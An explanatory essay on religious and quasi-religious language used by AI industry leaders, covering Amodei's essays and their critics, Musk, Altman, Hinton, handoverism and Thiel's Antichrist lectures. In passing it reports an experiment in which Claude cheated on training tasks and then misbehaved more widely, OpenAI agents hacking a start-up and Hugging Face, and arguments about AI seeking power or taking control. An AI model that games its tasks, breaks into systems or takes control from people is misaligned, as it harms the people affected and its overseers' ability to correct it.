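Amodei doesn't define "quasi-religious". From the context it seems to include certainty, a sensational tone and extreme demands, but these often appear separately. The 2025 petition made an extreme demand in dry prose, without claiming certainty. Evan Hubinger gave his alarming estimate calmly and demanded nothing. Using one label for all three traits makes it easy to dismiss a high estimate because of someone else's tone.

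Amodei also argues against certain doom on grounds that don't depend on the label. As he reconstructs their case, the pessimists argue that gaining power helps with nearly all of the many tasks developers train AI on, so a model may learn to seek power in general, and once deployed it will do so at humanity's expense. Amodei replies that this is "a vague conceptual argument" which people have mistaken for proof. It assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from.

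Amodei fears that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, or decide that humans deserve extermination for eating animals. His best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person" and began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the tasks, so it could go on thinking of itself as good.

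Mowshowitz considers the single-goal assumption a straw man. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples is exactly as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, since power is useful for either purpose. This addresses the number of goals, but Amodei also doubts that models pursue goals so relentlessly. Mowshowitz expects models' psychological quirks to disappear as they become more capable, much as human experts outgrow theirs within their specialities. No experiment on present models can settle whether this will happen, which is a good reason for both sides to remain uncertain.

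### Whether Amodei keeps his own rule

Amodei had already criticised optimists' use of religious language in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he objected to public figures, including the leaders of AI companies, who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see technological goals in essentially religious terms, and he wanted to avoid the "baggage" of science fiction. In a footnote to the January essay, he writes that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

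The 2024 essay breaks this rule in its title, which comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". Brautigan imagines people returning to nature to live among the animals while machines look after them all. In Christian teaching, grace is God's unearned favour, and the machines in the poem have taken over God's work of caring for his creatures. Readers still disagree about whether Brautigan was serious. Amodei links to the poem in a footnote without comment. He does admit breaking his rule about science fiction, after citing a novel by Iain M. Banks. He ends by calling the future he has described "a thing of transcendent beauty".

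The phrase "rite of passage" also refers to ritual. The anthropologist Arnold van Gennep popularised it in 1909 for ceremonies, such as initiations and weddings, that separate people from an old status, keep them in a threshold stage for a time and admit them to a new one. Elders who have been through the ceremony usually preside over it. Humanity has no such elders for advanced AI, and the scene from *Contact* may appeal to Amodei so much because the aliens could fill that role. But people also call driving tests rites of passage, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that he had ritual in mind.

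The religious language is harder to explain away in the essay's closing pages, which resemble a sermon in their order of temptation, trial and a choice between two ends. Amodei imagines the same story on "thousands of worlds", where one species after another learns to "shape sand into machines that think" and meets its "hardest and final challenge". He describes AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation can hardly restrain itself. He writes that humanity will either build a beautiful society or succumb to "slavery and destruction", depending on its character and determination, "our spirit and our soul". He calls for courage and warns that there is "no time to lose".

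In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, a Fortune article published the next day, Kahn (2026) called the essay both an "impassioned prophecy" and a "novella-length marketing message". He did not doubt Amodei's sincerity, but he pointed out that the measures Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable, which business customers like.

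Amodei rests his final hope on the idea that humanity has always found the strength it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". By his own standard of evidence, this is the weakest claim in the essay, because any species that still exists has survived every danger so far, and that record is weak evidence that it will survive the next one. Mowshowitz compares the strategy to those of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer.

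Near the beginning of the essay, Amodei lists ways he could be wrong, which prophets seldom do. "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood," he writes. He says AI might advance more slowly than he imagines, and some or all of the risks might never materialise. He wants the search for evidence to be honest enough to find "a lack of danger" if that is the truth. He repeats these concessions when he discusses regulation, which he wants to keep light partly because the sceptics may be right.

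Amodei largely follows his own rule on evidence but breaks the part about language. He uses religious words as imagery, and a fair reader would judge his argument separately from them, but the people he calls doomers could ask for the same treatment.

### Mowshowitz's objection and Amodei's defence

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and "quasi-religious" to discredit anyone much more worried than Amodei is, a version of the wider charge that fear of AI is a religion. A plain statement about a likely physical event does not become religious because the event would be enormous, and any future with powerful AI would sound like science fiction. He finds the complaint ironic coming from the head of a company "literally named Anthropic" who opens the essay with Carl Sagan.

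Mowshowitz also explains the backlash differently from Amodei, blaming a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake and the public's tendency to relax when a predicted disaster has not yet happened. He cites the investor Marc Andreessen, an opponent of AI regulation who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", as an example of quasi-religious talk. Neither he nor Amodei offers much evidence about what caused the backlash, and Amodei presents part of his account as an "impression". Mowshowitz concedes that some people worried about AI overreached, and thinks the 2023 letter calling for a pause was a mistake.

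His more practical objection is that "autonomy risks" is a euphemism. He writes that the phrase sounds civilised in a way that "AIs take over" or "everyone dies" does not, and that it gives people who would rather not listen an easy way to avoid the subject.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds to the essay in Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 75%, but says he doesn't think it is inevitable and "would just be relaxing" if he did. He also says that Amodei, who warns of a backlash against people worried about AI, contributes to it by calling them quasi-religious, and that nobody can answer Amodei because he doesn't say whom he means.

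Stewart's most serious criticism, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that Anthropic has reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company held that developers should assume they might be in a very dangerous situation until they had good evidence that they were not. In the January essay, Amodei makes much stronger action depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Both positions sound cautious, but when the evidence is poor, only the first requires a developer to hold back.

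Even so, Amodei's essay has much in its favour. He was writing for policymakers, some of whom denied that AI posed any risk, and such readers might well have stopped reading at "everyone dies". He can also be blunt, and writes several times about AI "exterminating" humanity. He describes his own company's alarming test results and tells the public to be alert to the power of firms like his. Stewart agrees with the essay's broadest message, that the stakes are very high and AI could end badly. Mowshowitz calls it a good essay in many respects and compares it favourably with the writings of Sam Altman.

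Amodei became blunter during the year. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a follow-up published by June, he wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and asked for binding regulation modelled on the agency that certifies American aircraft. He argued that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real, and that their concern is an example of democratic accountability. He rejected the idea, popular in his industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. He also insisted that his warnings about jobs did not make him a "prophet of doom". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was complaining that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism".

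### Inevitability and the developer's responsibility

Amodei says the dangers of powerful AI may never arrive, but he is much surer that somebody will build the technology. Near the end of the January essay, he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges "spontaneously" from data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable once humans invented the transistor, or arguably once they learned to control fire. If one company held back, he says, others would build it "nearly as fast", and autocracies would continue even if all the democracies held back.

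If the invention of the transistor made powerful AI probably inevitable, as Amodei suggests, then a company that builds it seems to have made no real choice and to bear no blame for the consequences. But elsewhere in the essay he describes Anthropic trying to form Claude's character and writing its constitution, which he compares to a letter from a dead parent, to be opened in adulthood. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he describes AI systems as "grown" rather than built, wording that Pope Leo XIV also uses. That description need not remove the developer's responsibility, since people who grow things choose what to plant, and the law commonly holds owners of dangerous animals responsible for bites they could not have predicted.

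Even if someone was always going to build powerful AI, a developer is still responsible for building it now and in this way. A chemist who makes nerve gas for a dictator is guilty even if another chemist was willing to do the job. The fact that others would build AI anyway does matter if taking part makes things better, and Amodei believes that a careful company at the front of the race makes things better. That is a claim about Anthropic's conduct, which outsiders can examine and dispute, and the history of the transistor has no bearing on it.

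Amodei also values delay highly when it comes from export controls. He wants to deny chips to autocracies for a few years so that democracies can "spend" that time building AI more carefully. If extra time is worth that much, he concedes something important with the words "nearly as fast", because a rival who arrives a few months later leaves a few more months for safety research.

Amodei dislikes the belief that doom is inevitable because it can be self-fulfilling, since people who hold it may stop trying to prevent doom. The belief that rival laboratories will never slow down can be self-fulfilling too. A laboratory that holds it has a reason not to slow down itself, and when it speeds up, it confirms the same belief in its rivals.

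Eight months later he changed his advice. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. In January he had allowed for a "slight moderation" of the pace, and for much stronger measures if the evidence grew, so he was not flatly contradicting himself. But he now assigned responsibility differently. In January he had described humanity as "about to be handed" its power, whereas he now wrote of a "we" who improve the models and can choose to do it more slowly.

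Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes such agreement among the major laboratories as rare and notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. At the end of November, Amodei published a second part, in which he revealed a training delay, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The January argument was always weaker on rival companies than on China, and two of the most prominent rivals had now supported going slower. But the laboratories may yet go back to racing, and no agreement among them binds China.

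Karpf rejects the premise altogether, writing that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. He doesn't want the industry to police itself, and he thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

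## Religious and humanist words in the speech of laboratory leaders

Amodei asked people to keep religious language out of the discussion, but other industry leaders had been using it for years. Elon Musk talked about demons long before he ran an AI company. Some leaders used such words to call for regulation, while others used them to reassure the public or ridicule a competitor.

### Musk's demon

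On 24 October 2014, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium asked Musk about AI, Silicon Republic reports. At the time, Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX and had only small investments in AI, which he said he held to keep an eye on the field. He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and added, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and said it doesn't work out. The transcript comes from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose advisory board Musk had joined a few months earlier.

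In European legends of magic, a summoner who wants a powerful servant takes precautions such as a pentagram, a five-pointed star that is supposed to hold the spirit back, and holy water, which is supposed to repel it. The Register's *UNCHAINING DEMONS which might DESTROY HUMANITY* (2014) connected Musk's remark with Doctor Faustus, the scholar who sells his soul to the devil. In Christopher Marlowe's play, Faustus believes his spell forced the devil Mephistopheles to appear, but Mephistopheles tells him he came of his own accord. In Goethe's version, a pentagram on the threshold fails to keep Mephistopheles out because one of its corners is slightly open. Alignment researchers have similar worries, that a system might obey for reasons of its own or that a safeguard might have a small gap. But Faustus knows he is trading away his soul, whereas Musk's summoner makes no bargain and is merely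 overconfident.

Musk used the demon as a metaphor. A Christian who believes in demons would call it a sin to summon one even if the pentagram contained it, whereas Musk objected only that the pentagram wouldn't work. His concern was prudence: he wanted to make sure that "we don't do something very foolish". Unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, the metaphor also assigns blame, because this sort of demon comes only when someone summons it.

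Musk proposed regulation, national and perhaps international. The Register reported him as saying that scientists increasingly think there should be oversight, while CSER reported him as saying that he was increasingly inclined to think so himself. Silicon Republic's wording agrees with CSER's, and Kedmey (2014), writing for Time, also understood the proposal as Musk's own. Regulation is much milder than the sensible advice in the demon story, which would be to leave the demon alone.

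In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. He co-founded OpenAI the next year and his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and his language changed. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes his more recent remark that if superintelligence went on to fill the galaxy, this would be "a great success condition" for such a boot loader. In a July 2026 interview he recommended that people "enjoy the ride", according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). He recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a start-up.

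In August 2026, Musk told employees of Cursor, which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before anyone else. Landymore (2026), who is openly hostile to Musk, reasonably asks in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* why it would matter who built an uncontrollable AI first. A possible answer is that a builder can give an AI decent values before losing control of it, though Landymore found no such argument in Musk's remarks. A year earlier, Max Tegmark had told AP that the heads of the four big American AI companies were "modern-day prophets" with four versions of one Gospel, in which AI is so dangerous "that I have to do it and nobody else". Tegmark meant this as an accusation, and Musk's argument at Cursor was close to the one he described.

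Musk changed his position again on 12 September, when he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call for a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He had also signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause.

### Altman's wonders and Zuckerberg's complaint

Sam Altman's best-known essay on superintelligence, *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025, is meant to calm people down. Futurists use "singularity" to mean the point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman (2025) writes that humanity is already "past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. An astronaut who crossed the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at the time, which fits Altman's prediction that living through the change will feel "impressive but manageable". Altman presumably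 did not intend the metaphor's other implication, that the astronaut cannot turn back and does not survive.

Altman's language is only faintly religious. He writes about "wonders" that soon become routine, a path that is "now lit", and people who may choose to "plug in" to computers through their brains. He mixes these with everyday facts, such as that an average ChatGPT query uses about as much electricity as an oven does in a little over a second. His last sentence has the grammar of a prayer but addresses no one: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." It is at most a religious image, as is his description of OpenAI's technology as "magic intelligence in the sky", which AP quotes.

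Altman favoured first solving the alignment problem, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Society would set "broad bounds" on what users may do. He didn't propose a pause or explain what should happen if the takeoff he had just announced outpaced the work on alignment. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts but objects that he is trying to persuade people everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be.

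The uneventful period lasted thirteen months, until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do, according to Berkowitz.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology at Knox College, told AP that Altman has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close. Geraci also thinks that people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion may look to AI for transcendence. Either motive would explain grand predictions without being evidence for or against them.

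Mark Zuckerberg made a similar complaint about his competitors in 2024, on a podcast where he was promoting Meta's AI. He said that people who talk about building "this one true AI" sound almost as if they think "they're creating God or something". He objected to the idea of a single godlike AI and favored having many AIs instead. Meta was then giving away its models so that other companies could adapt them, a policy that would have spread power more widely and that also hurt rivals who charged for theirs. In July 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue superintelligence too, a "personal" one for everybody, and that it would have to be careful about what it gave away.

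### Hinton on God and mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and now speaks as a critic of the industry, told AP that religion "will be in trouble". He said that once people create beings that think and act for themselves, they may realise that they are less special than they believed, and may stop believing that God made them in his image. Hinton uses the religious language literally here and isn't stating a faith of his own. The argument is weak as theology, because Christians have long believed in angels more intelligent than themselves without concluding that humans had lost the image of God. His prediction about what people will come to believe could still be correct.

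At an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that developers would fail to keep superintelligent machines submissive because the machines would be clever enough to get around any restraint. He said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he admitted he didn't know how.

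Hinton has given up on the kind of control that the pentagram represents in Musk's story, and hopes instead that AI will love us. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection points to a difficulty with comparing AI to a mother. A good mother constantly overrules her baby for its own good, which is acceptable partly because the baby will grow up.

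Hinton relies on political action as well as machines' kindness. He told AP that he wanted the public to understand the risks and pressure politicians, and in October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

### A church and a bonfire

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, used religious words about AI to state his beliefs. In 2015 he founded a church in California called Way of the Future, which became widely known two years later. Its stated mission was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The church taught that a superintelligent AI could count as a deity because its intellect would so far exceed ours, and that worship would help humans and machines live in harmony. Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that he hoped the machine would treat people as its beloved elders. This view implied that people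 should welcome the transfer of power to the machine and be on good terms with it.

Some commentators suspected that Levandowski's church was a joke or a way to avoid tax. He took no salary, and when he closed the church in 2021 he gave its funds, about $170,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, so he had evidently not profited from the church, and it had probably done little. He reopened it in 2023 and spoke of "a couple thousand people" who wanted a spiritual connection with AI.

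The journalist Karen Hao describes practices at OpenAI that resembled religious ritual in her history of the company, *Empire of AI* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that matches people at most intellectual work). At a retreat for senior staff, he put a wooden effigy in a fire pit and said it represented an AI that OpenAI had thought was aligned but then found to be deceptive. He said the company had a duty to destroy it, and set it on fire.

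Californians burn effigies for fun, notably at the Burning Man festival, so the fire alone isn't evidence of faith. Sutskever was acting out an image with a sober meaning that safety researchers would accept. Hao reports stronger evidence of belief elsewhere. Sutskever told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, and one researcher who heard him told Hao that Sutskever was among a group who expected AGI to bring about "a rapture". In some Protestant teaching, the rapture is when God takes believers up to heaven. But the word was the researcher's, and Sutskever might not accept it.

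In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team, co-led by Sutskever, that would work on aligning superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive, and in 2024 he left to found a company called Safe Superintelligence.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and stays within limits. His examples were medicine and clean energy, and he contrasted this aim with an open-ended race towards machines that act with unlimited autonomy. Humanism is a tradition that puts human dignity and welfare at the centre of ethics, and it has had both religious and secular followers. Suleyman's standard is therefore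 whether people benefit and remain in charge, so a benevolent machine god that took control from people would not meet it.

Microsoft turned this vocabulary into draft rules in September 2026, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and the completion of a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Customers pay for finished work, but an agent that can finish only by evading a restriction would have to give up and report failure.

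Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even a well-trained model would leave open one of the hardest questions, which is whose control counts, because a dictator who can switch the model off is also a human in control.

### The dispute over human free will

In the autumn of 2026, laboratory leaders began to argue publicly about whether people should stay in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He called this a "silent consensus" and said people held it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*).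 In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Ball added that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

Critics call the outlook "handoverism". Teslo heard a version of it from an employee of a large laboratory, who expected a hopefully benevolent "AI God" to rule humanity permanently. The employee didn't prefer this outcome but feared extinction more. Teslo also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls one possible arrangement "God". If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity". Alexander's "God" is a metaphor, but a nearly literal one, because he means a being wise and good enough to deserve obedience. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

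In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions, as well as an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is odd because researchers use "boxed" to describe a confined AI, and a confined ruler is subject to whoever controls its confinement.

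Supporters of handing control to AI draw an analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and it may be unethical to insist on driving. Likewise, if AI becomes demonstrably better at preventing disasters, people should let it do so. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, whereas an AI that governed a country would also choose the country's goals, and accident statistics can't show which goals people ought to want.

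Mills contrasted the view with statements by two rival executives. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In that sentence he used no religious word and proposed no way to prevent a handover. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, he had favoured deterrence, with states ready to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Altman had earlier in November called losing "all agency and control" in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports. At the UN Security Council in September, he had argued for human control and international oversight of powerful AI.

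The only plain statement of religious belief came from a politician, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland. Drawing on the Book of Genesis, he told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". On his view, handing that authority to machines would be wrong even if they governed well, because humans have no right to give it away.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governing a society, which he thought AI should never do, from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more autonomy could save many lives. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accepted that some uses of AI might have to slow down or stop,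 especially building more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also wrote that people should never sacrifice self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". This phrase uses the language of idolatry as a metaphor, although in January he had objected to quasi-religious thinking about AI.

Axios stood by its report, and a spokesperson told Castro that it "speaks for itself". Amodei's distinction accounts for most of the remarks Mills had collected. When he told The New York Times in February that "life-critical" decisions should go to AI, he could well have meant tasks, and he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. The distinction fits less well with a passage in his 2024 essay, where he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans.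 He offered this only as one possibility, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

"Free will" is also the wrong term for what Wang, Altman and Amodei were discussing, which was who holds political power. Philosophers and theologians use it for a person's capacity to choose, which people keep even under a dictator. Amodei's own word, "self-determination", is more accurate. Using "free will" makes any delegation to a machine sound like the loss of something essential to being human.

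Amodei accused some AI chief executives of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman, whose division had built its public identity on human control, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Anthropic is open to a similar complaint, because it said in the filing for its share sale that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next.

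Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer such support from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety favour a handover, although Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and suspects that OpenAI was behind much of the criticism. But he doubts that any of the companies has a workable alternative. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

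## Peter Thiel's lectures and essays on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that people will surrender power to a world government that promises to protect them from machines, whereas opponents of handoverism fear that people will surrender it to the machines themselves. He identifies the ruler of that government with the Antichrist. Many people could accept his secular argument that emergency powers over technology may turn into tyranny, but the theology makes the warning graver and much harder to argue with.

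### From San Francisco to Rome

In October 2024, Thiel told an interviewer from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that Nero was "a type of the Antichrist" and that Napoleon may have been another. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four lectures of about two hours each at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The first took place on 15 September, according to The Nerd Reich's *Inside Peter Thiel's Secret Antichrist Lectures* (2025), and the last on 6 October. The Acts 17 Collective, a non-profit that promotes Christianity in Silicon Valley, hosted the lectures, which sold out. Attendees were told to keep the contents off the record, but somebody leaked recordings to journalists, and The Washington Post published *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025) on 10 October.

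Thiel's first essay on the Antichrist, *Voyages to the End of the World*, written with Sam Wolfe, appeared in the November 2025 issue of First Things, a conservative religious magazine in New York. On 15 March 2026 he began another four lectures in a private room in Rome, close to the Vatican. Catholic universities at first associated with the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. First Things published Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, that July, on the 13th according to the National Catholic Reporter, or the 15th according to the church historian Massimo Faggioli in Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*.

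Thiel's sharpest remarks about AI come from the lectures, which the public knows only from leaks and listeners' accounts. The essays were published under his name, and the July essay mentions artificial intelligence once, in a list of dangers that young people fear.

### From fear of catastrophe to world government

Thiel moves freely between scripture, economics and comic books. Put in order, his argument has five steps:

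1. New technologies give people the means to destroy the world, and people become afraid.
2. Frightened people want safety more than they want freedom or progress.
3. The dangers cross borders, so safety seems to require a government that covers the whole world.
4. Such a government has no rival and nobody can leave it, so its power becomes total.
5. Its ruler is the Antichrist, who wins power by promising "peace and safety".

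The slogan "peace and safety" comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that sudden ruin will come just when people are saying those words. In a New York Times interview quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Thiel said that people's "default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance", and that the Antichrist would take over by talking "about Armageddon nonstop".

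The first three steps describe something that has happened before. In 1946, atomic scientists and their allies published *One World or None*, a book that argued for international control of the bomb. The theologian Douglas Farrow reports in *Corrupting the Katechon* that Thiel and Wolfe take up the same choice and rename it "Antichrist or Armageddon?" They reject both options and pray for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities".

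For the fourth step, Thiel argues that governments have already built much of the machinery. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes his list of "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". He connects these with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation, without which nobody can buy or sell. Few people will sympathise with a billionaire's complaint that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money", but one of his examples, the Patriot Act, is fair. Congress passed it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its rules for banks still apply a quarter of a century later. However, Congress has let some of the act's other surveillance powers lapse, so emergency powers don't always grow.

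### Why he calls AI safety advocates "legionnaires"

Thiel told his San Francisco audience that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) People in earlier centuries, he argues, might have expected a mad scientist like Dr Strangelove. He named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist": the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to halt work on superintelligence. He said they "argue for world government to stop science".

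Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel thinks legionnaires serve the Antichrist without knowing it. In Thiel's view, they campaign for treaties and moratoriums out of real concern, and a later ruler takes over the institutions they leave behind. Most warnings about AI hold its builders responsible for the danger, whereas Thiel holds the people who give the warnings responsible.

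Of the three people, Bostrom comes closest to Thiel's description, because he has written that a world in which anyone could make weapons of mass destruction might need global governance and very intrusive policing. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, by force if necessary, which is drastic but far short of stopping all science. Thunberg became famous for telling politicians to listen to scientists. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky.

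In response, Yudkowsky told The Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

### Solovyov's Antichrist and Bacon's island

Thiel's picture of a kindly Antichrist comes from a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who believes he is completing Christ's work. He writes a bestseller, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which offers everyone what they want without asking for any sacrifice. As ruler of the world, he calls a church council and offers Catholics a restored papacy, Orthodox Christians a centre of learning and Protestants a biblical institute. Most accept, but an old monk, Elder John, asks him what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His empire later collapses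 and Christ returns.

Solovyov's story supports Thiel's point that a tyrant may have good manners and popular policies, but it is less helpful as a guide to AI regulation. Elder John exposes the Antichrist by asking about his faith. Asking the drafters of a treaty on computer chips the same question would not show whether the treaty was dangerous.

In *Voyages*, Thiel and Wolfe find an earlier Antichrist in *New Atlantis*, a tale by the English philosopher Francis Bacon published after his death in 1626. Sailors reach Bensalem, an island whose research college aims at "the effecting of all things possible" and decides which of its discoveries to publish. Thiel and Wolfe translate the island's name as "son of peace" or "son of safety". They conclude, though Bacon doesn't say so, that a merchant named Joabin secretly runs the island and is the Antichrist. Part of their evidence is that Joabin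 is Jewish, as the Antichrist is in old Christian legends, a motif often used against Jews. They also cite his being gay, which they infer from their own joke about how the narrator knows he is circumcised. Farrow agrees that Bacon planted coded warnings in the story but calls Thiel and Wolfe's decoding unreliable.

The Antichrist of *Voyages* also differs from the Luddite of the lectures, since Bensalem's rulers have the best science in the world and the Luddite wants to abolish science. Farrow's summary reconciles the two by having the Antichrist either monopolise technology to stop progress or stop progress to monopolise technology. This account is coherent, but it implies that both a laboratory racing ahead and a regulator holding it back could be doing the Antichrist's work.

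### Girard, Schmitt and the katechon

Thiel learned his account of violence from René Girard, a French thinker who taught him at Stanford. Girard held that people copy one another's desires, end up wanting the same things and fight over them. In his view, societies restored calm by uniting against a scapegoat, but this stopped working once the story of the crucifixion showed that the victim was innocent. According to First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* (2026), a sympathetic reading of the lectures, Girard thought that societies that can no longer unite through sacrifice would seek a false peace by uniting around something else. Thiel suspects it will be fear of technology. A follower of Girard might also see something like scapegoating in Thiel's naming of three unpopular activists as soldiers of the Antichrist.

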